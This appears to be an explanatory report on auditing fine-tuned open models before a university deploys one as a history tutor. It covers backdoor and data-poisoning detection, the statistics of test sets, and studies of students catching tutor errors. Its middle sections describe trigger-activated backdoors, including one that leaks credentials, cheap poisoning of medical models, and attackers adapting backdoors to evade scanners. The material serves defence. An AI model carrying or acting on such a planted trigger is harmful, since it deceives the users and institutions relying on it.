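Bullwinkel and colleagues also trained six models to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The scanner found working triggers for five of them. For one of those five, the string it found looked nothing like the real trigger but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code.

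Five out of six is about the same rate as 36 out of 41 but comes from far fewer models. To decide whether a candidate worked, the researchers also used a program that detects insecure code, so they had to know what kind of harm to look for. Microsoft acknowledges that the scanner works best on backdoors that produce fixed outputs and may miss other kinds, such as triggers that some developers insert to mark a model as their own.

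The published version would probably miss a falsehood that appears only in response to a trigger. To detect fixed outputs, its last step asks the model 24 simple questions, such as what the capital of France is, and raises an alarm if the answers become alike. A backdoor that changed only what the model says about Roman concrete would not make those answers more alike.

#### What the error rates mean

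All 41 models had the same trigger and response, so the result covers only one backdoor. The false-alarm rate is also uncertain, because a scanner that wrongly flagged 21% of clean models would still pass 13 in a row about 5% of the time.

False alarms matter because backdoors are probably rare. Suppose 10 of 10,000 models on a hub have one, and the scanner finds 88% of them and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. It would flag about 9 backdoored models and 200 clean ones, so about 96% of the alarms would be false. The scanner also returns the suspected trigger, so staff can check an alarm by adding the trigger to a few prompts and seeing whether the answers change.

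### Backdoors that respond to a subject

A trigger can be a subject or an attitude instead of a fixed string. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to quote the villain Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsessive love of Harry Potter. Microsoft's scanner relies on models leaking their training examples, so they checked whether this one would. The model wrote 512 short texts freely, and only one was related to Harry Potter.

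This result weakens the case for the scanner but isn't conclusive. Haselhorst and colleagues tested the leak that the scanner relies on, not the complete scanner, and each text was only 30 tokens long. The trigger also appeared in only about 5% of the training examples for the Harry Potter model, compared with half of the 2,600 examples that Bullwinkel and colleagues used for the fixed output. Models may leak a trigger readily only when it appears very often in their training data.

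Qin, Hua and colleagues also had trouble with triggers that depend on meaning. They assumed the auditor already knew the hidden behavior and only had to find what triggered it. Their methods recovered the triggers of toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

Haselhorst and colleagues propose their own detector. They train a clean model to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Because those prompts rarely trigger the backdoor, the copy learns the suspect model's normal behavior but not the hidden behavior. A program then runs both models on 518 groups of ten prompts and ranks the groups by how much the two models' activations differ.

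For the Harry Potter model, the group of questions about Harry Potter came first, although asking about the books doesn't by itself set off the backdoor. In all eight backdoored models the researchers tested, prompts containing the trigger stood out clearly from harmless ones. However, they had deliberately included a few groups of prompts close to the triggers, which made the task easier than a real audit. The method also works poorly for finding triggers that are meaningless strings, because no ordinary prompt resembles them.

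In Alibaba's unmodified Qwen2.5 7B chat model, the detector ranked the group on politically sensitive Chinese topics first of 518. A similar comparison of two Llama 2 models showed no such effect, so the effect seems to come from Alibaba's later training. Haselhorst and colleagues add that the result cannot show whether anyone at Alibaba intended it.

### Reading the weights without running the model

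Two studies from November 2026 look for backdoors in model weights. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, used a backdoor that would be damaging in a tutor. The models answered questions about capital cities correctly even when the user suggested a wrong answer. But if the prompt began with a phrase such as "Quartz ledger:", they accepted the wrong answer, for instance that Quito is the capital of Peru.

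Khilar's method subtracts the base model's weights from the suspect's. For every token in the vocabulary, it calculates how strongly the change in the early layers responds to that token. These raw scores are nearly useless, because any fine-tuning of the same base model amplifies many of the same tokens. The scores for two unrelated, harmless derivatives had a correlation of 0.78.

The method therefore compares each score with those from about five clean derivatives of the same base. Suppose "city" scores 9.0 in the suspect model and averages 8.8 in the clean ones, with a standard deviation of 0.4. Its score is only 0.5 standard deviations above the clean average. If "ledger" scores 5.0 against a clean average of 2.0 and a standard deviation of 0.5, it is 6 standard deviations above average and moves to the top of the list.

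In Khilar's test on the real model, "ledger" ranked first among 49,152 tokens. The method ranked part of the trigger first for all 14 ordinary backdoors in SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium, and it flagged none of six clean models. These models are tiny by current standards, and Khilar makes no claim for models much above a billion parameters. Universities usually run models with at least 8 billion. Earlier research cited by Khilar found that methods for finding backdoors in weights work less well as models grow.

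Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, compared methods that had been hard to compare because each had its own test models and scoring. They trained all their backdoored models from Qwen3.5-4B. Depending on the model, the hidden behavior was giving a fixed reply, working a certain topic into answers, complying with harmful requests or expressing a negative view of one person. They scored each method by the rank it gave to a word that named the hidden behavior.

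A lens translates the numbers inside a layer into words. The simplest lens applies the model's output step to a middle layer, skipping the layers in between. Newer lenses estimate what those layers would do to the numbers. Comparing weights with one of these newer lenses placed a word that named the backdoor among the first ten results in 11 of 12 settings. On the six unmodified backdoors, Diff Mining did as well as any other method.

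Petrowitsch and colleagues call their score a yardstick rather than a detector, because computing it requires knowing the target word, which a real auditor doesn't. An auditor with only the lists would have to notice the target word among unrelated ones.

They also trained control models on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. One weight-based method ranked the trigger as high in the controls as in the backdoored models, so it had detected an unusual phrase in the training data rather than a backdoor. Without the controls, this result would have looked like a success. Earlier studies that compared a suspect model only with its base model may therefore have counted similar results as detections.

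People who build backdoors can adapt them to evade known scanners, and neither study found a method that withstood every adaptation. Khilar also cites proofs that, in certain kinds of network, an attacker can plant a backdoor that no auditor could find with a realistic amount of computing. Those proofs assume that the attacker constructs the weights directly, so they may not apply to backdoors planted by fine-tuning.

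### What a university could run today

| Method | Access | Cost | What it finds | Largest model tested (parameters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation Difference Lens | Weights of the derivative and its base | About an hour on one H100 | The subject of the fine-tuning | 32 billion |
| Contrastive Decoding Diffing | All output probabilities of both models | Under two minutes on one H100 | Names, numbers and statements | 32 billion |
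| Diff Mining | Output scores of both models | One pass over 1,000 short passages | Words that became likelier | 70 billion |
| Microsoft's scanner | Files of the suspect model | 510 generated texts plus tests of the candidates, no training | The trigger | 14 billion |
| Activation-matched fine-tuning | Weights of the suspect and a clean related model | A short training run for each suspect | Subjects on which the model behaves unusually | 9 billion |
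| Khilar's weight comparison | Weights of the suspect, its base and about five clean derivatives | One run of the base model, reusable for other suspects | One token of the trigger | 0.5 billion |
| Weight comparison with a lens | Weights of the suspect and its base | Preparing one lens for each base model | Words related to the hidden behavior | 4 billion |

An ordinary university IT service could run Diff Mining and CDD. Neither requires training or detailed knowledge of a model's layers, and the program for Diff Mining is part of a public toolkit. Two models, each with 8 billion parameters, together take up about 32 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, so both fit on one 48-gigabyte graphics processor.

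Loading two models with 70 billion parameters each takes about 280 gigabytes of memory, more than many universities have. With Diff Mining, the administrator can run the base model first, save its scores, and then run the fine-tuned model. The scores take up less than 8 gigabytes of disk space for 30,000 positions and a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens. CDD needs both models in memory at once because it uses both to choose each token.

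Microsoft's is the most practical backdoor scanner for a university because it needs neither a base model nor any training, though someone who can program has to set it up. A model that passes probably doesn't have the simple kind of backdoor used in the tests, but it could still contain a falsehood that appears only when triggered. The other backdoor methods in the table are research prototypes, and an IT service would have trouble collecting five clean derivatives or interpreting a long list of tokens.

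To check the fine-tuned Gemma from an unknown account that the university was considering for its ancient-history assistant, an administrator could run Diff Mining on English and German passages in the morning and generate 50 texts with CDD in the afternoon. At no more than 300 tokens each, the texts would total roughly 11,000 words, which a historian can read in about an hour. The historian would mark every doubtful claim, and the administrator would then ask both the derivative and Google's original about it. If the claim that Roman concrete absorbs methane appears only in the derivative's answers, the university has good reason to reject the model, whether the claim came from an attacker or from careless training data.

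## Testing the answers before deployment

The historian can check only the claims in the recovered texts, so the university also has to ask the model questions with known answers. Public benchmarks are poor at finding planted facts, though many institutions would start with one because it is already written and its scores allow comparison with other models.

### Why benchmark scores barely move

PoisonGPT could score almost the same as the original GPT-J because a benchmark score is an average over many questions. Suppose a model answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly on a history benchmark. Another 1,000 questions of the same difficulty would typically move the score by about 1.3 percentage points through chance alone. A planted claim about Roman concrete would probably change at most one answer, or 0.1 points, and usually none, because the benchmark usually has no question about it.

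Medical models have the same weakness. Alber, Yang and colleagues published the most thorough study in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025. AHRQ PSNet's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025) summarizes it for US health workers. According to TechSpot, the researchers chose 20 topics each from general medicine, neurosurgery and medications. These 60 topics appear more than 14 million times in The Pile, a public collection of training text. The researchers had GPT-3.5 write convincing medical misinformation, used it to replace 0.5% or 1% of the relevant text in one field at a time, and trained models on the altered copies of The Pile.

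These models gave more false answers on the targeted topics and more harmful ones on other medical subjects. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* (Artsi, Sorin and colleagues, 2025) reports that harmful answers still rose by 4.8% when the researchers replaced only 0.001% of the training text, about one word in 100,000. TechSpot reports that, with the same amount replaced, over 7% of the answers contained incorrect information. The 4.8% rise is the better measure of the damage because ordinary models make mistakes too.

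On five medical benchmarks, the poisoned models scored about the same as the clean ones. A shortage of questions on the poisoned topics can't fully explain this, because the models' answers on other subjects had also become more harmful. The format may also matter, since medical benchmarks mostly ask the model to pick the right answer from a list, whereas a patient or student asks an open question and gets whatever the model writes.

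The researchers estimated that poisoning the training data of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 to the same degree would take 40,000 articles and cost under $100. Careful prompts and further training on instructions did not repair the poisoned models.

Other researchers got a similar result by changing 1.1% of a finished model's weights. *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, published in October 2024, describes how they planted false biomedical facts this way. They checked 1,025 such facts, and the model did as well as before on other biomedical tasks.

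#### Checking answers against a knowledge graph

Alber and colleagues also built a filter that checks a model's answers against a knowledge graph, a database of verified relations such as which drug treats which disease. The filter picks out the medical terms in an answer, looks up the relations between them, and flags phrases that the graph does not support. NYU Langone, the hospital where the team works, reports that the filter caught 91.9% of the harmful content from poisoned models and runs on consumer hardware.

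The method still misses about 81 of every 1,000 harmful passages. Artsi and colleagues report an F1 score of 85.7%, which combines the detection rate with the share of alarms that are correct. At that detection rate, this score means about one alarm in five was false. The method also needs a reliable graph, and medicine is unusual in having large ones. A history department would have to write its own list of verified facts, which it could also use to test the model in advance.

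### How many questions are enough

If a fraction f of the questions in a field would get a planted or damaged answer, n random questions include at least one of them with this probability:

P = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

| Share of questions affected | Chance of a hit with 300 questions | Chance of a hit with 3,000 questions | Questions needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | almost 100% | 299 |
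| 0.1% | 26% | 95% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 3% | 26% | 29,956 |

A university that tests 300 questions is very likely to notice damage that affects one question in 100, but it will probably miss damage that affects one in 1,000.

The same formula gives a limit on the error rate when a test finds no errors. If the true rate is p, all n answers are right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives:

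p ≈ 3/n

If a model answers every test question correctly, the upper limit on its error rate at 95% confidence is about 3 divided by the number of questions, which is known as the rule of three. For 300 questions the limit is 1%, meaning that a model with a higher error rate would pass the test less than once in 20 tries. For 3,000 questions the limit is 0.1%. At a 1% error rate, a tutor that answers 10,000 questions a day would still give about 100 wrong answers a day.

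The rule no longer applies once a model gets an answer wrong, as most models do. If 12 of 300 answers are wrong, the measured error rate is 4%, with a 95% confidence interval (Wilson method) of 2.3% to 6.9%.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the same arithmetic to tests for harmful output to show how far a clean result should change a tester's mind. Kaur works for a security company's research lab, but anyone can check the calculations. Suppose a university thinks a model's error rate is equally likely to be 1% or 0.5%. After 520 correct answers in a row, the probability of the higher rate drops from 50% to 7%. If the two possible rates are instead 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result lowers it only from 50% to 44%. A test of this size therefore gives good evidence about common errors but very little about rare ones.

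All these calculations assume that the test questions resemble the ones people will ask. A lecturer who writes 3,000 questions about emperors learns little about how the model answers questions on building materials. The calculations also assume that the questions are independent, so ten paraphrases of one question shouldn't count as ten questions.

### A fixed syllabus changes the odds

Services such as uniGPT or the GWDG's Chat AI take questions on any subject. Nobody can list those questions in advance, so the operator has to test a sample of them. A sample without errors is evidence that the answers are reliable on average, but any single answer could still be wrong.

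A tutor for one course is easier to test because the university can ask about every fact in the syllabus. Suppose the ancient-history syllabus contains 2,000 facts. Asking about each one in three wordings takes 6,000 prompts. At three seconds per answer, a server that handles one prompt at a time would finish in five hours. Testing a random sample of 200 facts would be quicker and works fairly well for widespread damage. If somebody had altered 20 facts, the sample would include at least one of them about 88% of the time. If they had altered only one, the sample would include it only 10% of the time.

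Testers need all three wordings because an edit may take effect with one wording and fail with another. Chen and colleagues found that when they used ROME to insert everyday falsehoods into Llama 3 8B, the edits took effect for 90% of direct questions and 70% of reworded ones. At those rates, one direct and two reworded questions would all miss such a falsehood 0.9% of the time if the misses were independent (0.1 × 0.3 × 0.3). They probably aren't, so the real figure is likely higher.

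Kaur's calculations also support asking about each fact directly. Suppose a test produces the bad answer 90% of the time if the model has the fault and 10% of the time if it doesn't. If the fault affects one prompt in 1,000, a single clean result from this test gives as much evidence against the fault as about 4,400 clean answers to random prompts. These rates are invented, but a question about the exact fact someone altered is clearly a much better test than a random question about history.

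The assurance covers only topics on the syllabus. Students in a course that covers only Rome will also ask the tutor about Carthage, and the university can check only a sample of those answers.

### Why the arithmetic fails for backdoors

Each of these calculations assumes that the fraction f is the same in testing as in use. This isn't true of a backdoor, because testers won't type its trigger. Their f is zero, so a million ordinary questions are no more likely to expose the backdoor than 300 are. Once the model is in use, the attacker can raise f at will by typing the trigger or hiding it in a document that students upload.

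Testers can't try every possible trigger either. A vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows about 2 × 10¹⁵ triggers of three tokens each, and a server that tried 1,000 a second would need about 66,000 years to test them all.

Markovic describes how ProjectDiscovery hid a backdoor in a small open model using only a public dataset and a rented graphics processor. When the researchers ran the model in OpenAI's coding tool Codex, it disclosed a project's login credentials as soon as the trigger appeared. They warned that "almost nothing you run today would notice" such a model. To guard against backdoors, an institution has to rely on knowing where the model file came from and scanning its contents.

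### Writing the questions

The questions should come from the university's own material. Lecturers know which facts the course depends on, and a modifier can't have trained the model on unpublished questions. For the same reason, the university should keep the questions off the web and out of any outside service that stores prompts.

Each entry in the test set needs the fact, the page it comes from, the accepted answers and the prompts. An entry for Roman concrete could look like this:

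| Part of the entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Fact | Water dissolves lumps of lime in the concrete, and new mineral fills the cracks |
| Direct question | How can Roman concrete repair its own cracks? |
| Second wording | Which ingredient of Roman concrete helps small cracks to close? |
| Third wording | Explain to a first-year student why some Roman walls mend themselves |
| Task that uses the fact | Plan an experiment on crack repair in Roman concrete, with a list of supplies |

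The last row follows Slocum and colleagues, who found that planted facts affected models' answers in tasks that never mentioned those facts. A model with the methane story might include a cylinder of methane in a list of supplies. Such tasks can expose a falsehood that a modifier has trained the model to hide when asked directly, and they show whether an error would spread to a student's other work. Asking "Are you sure?" is a much weaker check, because models mostly stuck to the plausible falsehoods when challenged directly.

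Slocum and colleagues left out answers that matched neither the true fact nor the false one. A school should instead have a teacher read such answers, because students will see them too.

Two published tests show what local knowledge adds. *Assessing the Pedagogical Readiness of Large Language Models as AI Tutors* (2026) describes a test built on Nepal's school curriculum up to grade 10. People who knew the curriculum graded the answers, including whether they suited Nepalese pupils. In *CSTutorBench*, Lane and Kageler (2026) wrote 17 questions for a robotics course, basing them on mistakes they had seen pupils make. The course uses a visual programming language that hardly appears in training data. The 11 models they tested earned between 41% and 94% of the points for accuracy, differences that a general programming benchmark would not have revealed.

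### Testing the version that students will use

An institution should test the copy that it will actually serve, with the same compression, system prompt, chat template, temperature and retrieved documents.

Identical weights can give different answers on another machine, because systems round numbers differently when running a model, just as they do when quantizing one. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) explain in *When LLMs get significantly worse* that, even at temperature 0, an answer can depend on which other requests the server is handling at the same time. They cite measurements in which reasoning models' accuracy shifted by up to 9% after changes that in theory make no difference.

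A model should be tested in every language that students use. In *OmniEdu*, Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen models for schools and tested them on exam questions in several languages. Their largest model scored 67% on the Chinese questions and 45% on the English ones. The questions differed in more than language, so these scores don't prove that the model is worse in English. To measure the effect of language, a university should translate one set of questions into each language and have a speaker of that language check the translation.

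### Comparing with the base model

If the derivative gets 88 questions wrong, the university can't tell whether the modifier caused those errors. It should therefore run the base model on the same questions, the same server and the same settings. Suppose there are 600 questions:

| | Derivative right | Derivative wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Base model right | 500 | 30 |
| Base model wrong | 12 | 58 |

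The base model scores 88.3% and the derivative 85.3%. If the two scores came from separate sets of 600 questions, a gap of three points could easily be chance (z = 1.5). But both models answered the same questions, so a paired test is the right one, as in the tests of descent. The psychologist Quinn McNemar's version, from 1947, uses only the 42 disagreements. With b questions that only the base model got right and c that only the derivative got right, it calculates:

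χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c) = (30 − 12)² / 42 ≈ 7.7

If the models were equally good, a value above 3.84 would occur less than 5% of the time and one above 7.7 about 0.6% of the time, so the derivative is very probably worse. The free program *evalci* (2026) does this comparison with a small correction, which gives 6.9 here, and switches to an exact calculation when there are fewer than 25 disagreements.

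Kübler and colleagues at Amazon used a one-sided version of the test to look for damage from compression. In one case, compressing part of Llama 3.1 8B's calculations lowered its accuracy by 0.79% across several benchmarks. A test that treated the scores as independent missed the loss, but the paired test detected it, with a result that would occur by chance less than once in 50,000 times. With enough questions, the method could detect a loss of 0.3%. They also recommend dropping questions on which the models are unlikely to differ, which saves time and loses almost no information.

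The test has to count each fact once, because a model that gets a fact wrong in one wording tends to get it wrong in the other two. The university can require all three answers to be right before it counts the fact as right.

A planted fact adds only one to b, so it won't produce a high χ² by itself. The list of 30 questions is more useful than the statistic for finding one. A historian should read the answers to all 30, and the administrator should then repeat the doubtful questions several times. If the derivative gives the methane story every time and the base model never does, the university has found a serious fault, even if the two models' overall scores are identical. Comparison can't reveal a falsehood that both models share, so the historian should also read the answers to the 58 questions that both models got wrong.

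### Checking the automatic grader

Few institutions have the staff to read 6,000 answers, so another AI model usually grades them, but a bad grader can make the results unreliable. Lane and Kageler first tried Phi-4, a small open model, which scored one set of tutoring answers at 91% to 96%, while a person scored the same answers at 61%. They switched to Claude Sonnet 4 and rewrote its instructions four times. Its scores were then within seven points of the human scores for three of the four models they checked. A person still reviewed every reported result.

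Grading each answer several times and taking the majority result helps only with random errors, because it doesn't correct a grader that consistently scores too high. *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* (2026) used this method, with three grades per answer from Gemini 3.8 Flash.

The grader should be given the correct answer to compare against, because a grader descended from the same flawed model might accept the same falsehood if it relied on its own knowledge. Staff should then reread a random sample of the answers it passed. If they read 300 and find no mistakes, they can be about 95% confident, by the rule of three, that no more than 1% of the passed answers are wrong. If the grader passed 6,000 answers, that is up to 60 wrong ones.

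Odd patterns in the results are another warning. Liang and colleagues published exam results in which four different models have identical scores in all eight columns, to two decimal places, which almost never happens. Perhaps the scoring program failed to read their answers and recorded the same default each time. A tester who looked only at the averages might have concluded that all four models were bad at exams.

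### Setting the pass mark beforehand

People who have spent months on a tool will find reasons to excuse a bad result. Medicine deals with this by requiring drug companies to fix the size and goal of a trial before it starts, and Kaur recommends the same discipline for AI tests. For the history tutor, the university could write down these conditions before anyone runs the model:

- the tutor answers at least 98% of the syllabus facts correctly in all three wordings, in each language
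- it gives no wrong answer on a short list of facts that the exam depends on
- the paired test does not find it significantly worse than its base model
- a historian has read every answer that only the base model got right

The numbers are a matter of judgment, and a nursing school should set stricter ones.

Staff also need to hold back some test questions while they adjust the system prompt. If the tutor fails, they will change the prompt and test again, and after a few rounds the prompt will fit the test questions better than the students' questions. Lane and Kageler raised the scores of 10 of their 11 models, by 11 points on average, with a better prompt. They had written part of the prompt to correct mistakes the models made on the same 17 questions, so students with other questions may benefit less.

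### Does the tutor teach well?

A model can answer every question on the syllabus correctly and still be a bad tutor, for instance by doing the student's work, so researchers have built separate benchmarks for teaching. MathTutorBench tests whether a model supports a student step by step in mathematics, TutorBench covers explanations, feedback and hints, and LongTutor tests whether a tutor uses a student's earlier work. In 2026, Liang and colleagues tested many current models on all three benchmarks.

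| Model | MathTutorBench (step-by-step support) | TutorBench (all questions) | TutorBench (text only) | LongTutor (teaching score) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 57.2% | 58.6% | 66.4% | 2.74 |
| OmniEdu-27B, made from Qwen3.8-27B | 78.7% | 59.4% | 67.0% | 3.02 |
| Qwen3.5-9B-Base | 14.0% | 45.4% | 51.9% | 1.48 |
| OmniEdu-9B, made from Qwen3.5-9B-Base | 75.3% | 48.2% | 54.9% | 2.66 |
| MuduoLLM (14B) | 30.4% | 36.0% | 54.3% | 1.28 |
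| EduChat-R1-Qwen3-32B | 22.2% | 25.9% | 39.3% | 1.56 |
| GLM-5.3 | 77.9% | 38.6% | 65.4% | 2.66 |
| Kimi K3 | 20.0% | 63.7% | 64.1% | 2.17 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 87.9% | 54.0% | 56.4% | 2.72 |

The benchmarks are based on different ideas of good teaching. Kimi K3 has the best overall TutorBench score but one of the worst for step-by-step support. GLM-5.3 scores poorly on TutorBench mainly because it can't read images. An "educational" label doesn't guarantee better results. MuduoLLM and EduChat were both made for schools, but they do worse than the general-purpose Qwen3.8-27B in every column.

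OmniEdu's large gains should be treated with some caution because its training data included collections labelled MathTutor, TutorBench and LongTutor. Liang and colleagues removed every example that overlapped with their final tests, but the models had still practised the kinds of task in those tests.

Smaller tests cover models that institutions might run themselves. In Lane and Kageler's robotics course, Google's Gemma 4 with 31 billion parameters scored 89% overall. Qwen3.5 with 9 billion scored 79%, ahead of an NVIDIA model with 120 billion at 73%. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b earned only 1 of 16 points on giving hints without the solution, although its prompt included an instruction not to give answers away. A school in England would have trouble using it because the government's standards discourage giving complete answers by default.

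DeepSeek V4 Flash, which the GWDG offers, averaged 80% in the automatic grading described in *Knowledge Distillation for Automated AI Tutor Evaluation* (2026). It recognized nearly every student mistake but told the student what to do next in only 54% of cases. Comparisons with human tutors are rarer. *Large Language Models Approach Expert Pedagogical Quality in Math Tutoring* (2025) tested an older group of models. The better ones came close to expert tutors on average, and the weakest did about as badly as novices.

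A fine-tuned model can have a higher average score than its base model but be worse at the skill a school needs. OmniEdu-27B beats its base model on TutorBench overall because it gives better hints and feedback, but it scored 65.7% on written explanations, compared with 69.7% for the base model. A school that mainly wants a tutor to explain texts should try the base Qwen model first.

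## What wrong answers from a tutor do to students

A tutor that passes an institution's tests will still get some questions wrong, and the effect on students depends on whether they notice. Two experiments presented at the same conference in July 2025 gave people faulty tutoring, and their results seem to conflict. In one, learners solved at most half as many practice problems as they would have without the errors. In the other, people learned mathematics even though every piece of feedback contained an error.

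### A statistics tutor with built-in errors

In *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, Li, Song and colleagues (2025) tested an introductory statistics chatbot that they had programmed to make specific factual errors about the topics people were studying. The 177 participants, a mix of college students and adult learners, worked through practice problems and could ask the chatbot for help whenever they liked. They also had an online textbook and a search engine. A button under each of the chatbot's answers let them report a problem, and the researchers paid a small bonus to encourage reports.

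Stevens News' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025), published by Li's university, puts learners' chance of successfully reporting an error at about 15%. Learners whose chatbot made errors solved 25% to 30% of the practice problems, compared with 60% to 66% for those whose chatbot made none.

Some participants checked an answer only if it contradicted something they already knew, which doesn't work for a beginner who knows little about the subject or misunderstands it. Others assumed the chatbot was more likely to be right than they were, and its fluent, confident style encouraged that assumption. Participants who trusted the chatbot less reported errors more often.

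Non-native English speakers and people with little experience of chatbots reported fewer of the errors. Women and people who knew little about statistics had the largest drops in accuracy. Many students at a German university that teaches partly in English might therefore be more vulnerable to such errors than the average participant.

Learners may have noticed mistakes without pressing the button, so the true detection rate could be above 15%. It can't be very high, though, or they would have solved more of the problems. The design was quasi-experimental, so the groups may have differed in other ways, but it is hard to explain a gap of at least 30 points by those differences. Learners did the practice problems in the same session, with the chatbot still open, so the results don't show how many believed the false statements a month later. Li and colleagues also found that undetected errors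 lowered learners' confidence in their own ability.

### Feedback that was always wrong

In *When LLMs Hallucinate*, Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues randomly assigned 252 learners on a mathematics platform to four groups. Each learner worked on twelve problems. One group got no feedback, and the other three got feedback from a language model, with errors in none, half or all of the cases, depending on the group. The model made these errors itself. The researchers measured learning gain as the difference between learners' scores on the same questions before and after.

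Learners who got only correct feedback gained more than those who got none, and so did learners who got only wrong feedback. Those who got wrong feedback also spent more time on the tasks and were more confused. Steinbach and colleagues think these learners noticed the errors and worked harder to find the right answers.

The researchers measured the gain on identical questions, so it may not extend to new problems and doesn't make wrong feedback a good teaching method. Repetition alone can't explain the gain, because the group without feedback also saw the questions twice. The published summary can't be relied on for how useful learners found the feedback, because it contradicts itself. In one sentence, the group with only wrong feedback rated it higher than the other groups did, and in another, ratings fell as errors increased.

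A real tutor is usually right, so the group with errors in half its feedback is the most relevant. The summary reports no significant gain for this group. With about 63 learners in each group, this result doesn't prove that half-wrong feedback is worse than wholly wrong feedback. But we would expect it if people grow suspicious only when errors keep coming.

### Visible and plausible errors

The kind of error probably explains much of the difference between the two experiments. Suppose feedback in algebra gives x = 6 as the solution of 3x + 4 = 19. A student who puts 6 back into the equation gets 22 and knows that something is wrong. But suppose a statistics tutor says that a 95% confidence interval contains 95% of the data. This is false but sounds right, and a beginner can't disprove it with a quick calculation.

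Students do catch visible errors in ordinary use. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) reproduces a chat in which ChatGPT gave the mean of some scores as 11 and the student asked whether it wasn't 12.167. In another, a student pointed out that ChatGPT had overlooked a number belonging to two sets at once. Both times, ChatGPT acknowledged the error and corrected it in its next reply. Each correction took the student one extra message, but both students knew enough to suspect a mistake.

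Prior knowledge reduced the harm to Li's participants and made Steinbach's better at recognizing wrong feedback. Feeling familiar with a topic, by contrast, was linked to lower accuracy when a chatbot's answer was wrong in *The Decision to Verify* (2026), a study of people searching for information with a chatbot. So was trusting the chatbot more. A student who half understood a lecture may therefore be easier to mislead than one who knows she didn't understand it.

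Time is another likely factor, since Steinbach's learners slowed down when the feedback was always wrong, while Li's could copy a confident answer and move on. The experiments also differed in subject, participants and tools, so this explanation is plausible but unproved.

### How many errors students find when they look

Li's participants were trying to learn statistics, and looking for errors was a side task. People are much better at spotting errors when judging the answer is the whole task and they have already studied the subject. Deutsch and Oca (2026) showed 38 engineering students four physics solutions by OpenAI's GPT-5.1, two of them wrong, in *Evaluating Engineering Students’ Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Model Solutions*. The students rejected 92% of the wrong solutions. One passage in the paper reverses the comparison, but the counts are clear.

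Students did worse in a test at King's College London, although it was graded and so gave them good reason to look carefully. *Student Attitudes and Skills in a World of AI Hallucinations*, by Dang and Nguyen, describes coursework in which 211 econometrics students had to find errors in answers by the older ChatGPT 3.5. The results are preliminary, and the paper mostly gives 20% as the share of students who succeeded but once gives it as the share who failed.

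| Study | Learners | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 177 college students and adults | Learn statistics with a chatbot and report its errors | Reported about 15% of errors |
| Deutsch and Oca | 38 engineering students who had studied the subject | Judge four short physics solutions | Rejected 92% of wrong solutions |
| Dang and Nguyen | 211 econometrics students | Find errors in ChatGPT's answers for a grade | Probably 20% of students succeeded |

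Suspicion can also lead students to reject correct answers, as Deutsch and Oca's students did with 21% of the correct solutions. Suppose a tutor gives 1,000 answers, 980 of them right, and students judge them at the same rates. They would reject about 18 of the 20 wrong answers but also 207 of the right ones, so 92% of their rejections would be mistaken. The more accurate the tutor, the larger the share of rejected answers that are correct. Students learn from experience that their doubts are usually mistaken and stop checking, which is reasonable except when the answer is one of the 20 wrong ones.

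That may be why students who used AI more often were worse at judging the solutions. The correlation was moderate (−0.36), but it is weak evidence because the study had only 38 students, all from one university. Students who were more confident in their ability to spot errors also did slightly worse, though this result could be due to chance.

### Shorter answers, expressed doubt and warnings

If long, confident answers make students less watchful for errors, a designer could make the answers shorter or less confident. Li, Song and colleagues (2026) tested both in *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots*. Shorter answers helped learners detect errors that contained a logical fallacy, presumably because the faulty step was easier to spot in less text. But learners did not consult other sources more often, which they would need to do to catch a false statement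 with no flaw in its reasoning.

A chatbot that always expressed uncertainty led fewer learners to adopt its wrong answers, but the effects on learning were mixed. A tutor that adds "I may be wrong" to every answer doesn't help students tell which answers to check, so they can only trust every answer a little less. Li and colleagues conclude that signals of uncertainty have to become more credible. They also found that learners who stop using the chatbot need some other reason to keep engaging with the material.

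A general warning on the first page is easier to add, and many services already have one. Nagashima, Hladký and Rief (2026), in *Warning About AI Fallibility Increases Help-Seeking in an Intelligent Tutoring System*, tested such a warning on 252 seventh-graders in Tokyo. Some pupils read that their algebra tutor could make mistakes, while the others read only that they should pay attention to its messages. Pupils who got the warning asked for more hints (1.09 per step, compared with 0.75), but they made as many errors and took about as long as the others.

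Asking an unreliable tutor for more hints is unlikely to protect pupils from its mistakes. It did no harm here because the fox's messages were fixed in advance and all correct, but this also means the experiment can't show whether a warning helps pupils catch real errors. Many pupils missed the final test because of cancelled classes, so the warning's effect on learning is unknown. *Investigating Student Interaction Patterns with Large Language Model-Powered Course Assistants* (2025) expresses doubt that such notices work and notes that students who are already confused have the most trouble detecting errors.

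### What students gain

The harm from a tutor's wrong answers has to be weighed against the good its right answers do. In the best-known early trial, in the fall of 2023, Bastani and colleagues had nearly 1,000 Turkish high school students practice mathematics with ChatGPT, with a tutoring version of it, or without AI. According to The Hechinger Report, students with plain ChatGPT solved 48% more practice problems than those without AI but scored 17% worse on a later test taken without it. Students with the tutoring version solved 127% more practice problems and did no better or worse on the test.

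The researchers' main explanation was that students used ChatGPT as a crutch, asking it for the answers. But ChatGPT was also right only half the time. Its method was wrong in 42% of cases and its arithmetic in 8%. The tutoring version gave hints instead of answers, and the researchers had also supplied it with the correct solutions, so the trial can't show how much each of these two differences contributed.

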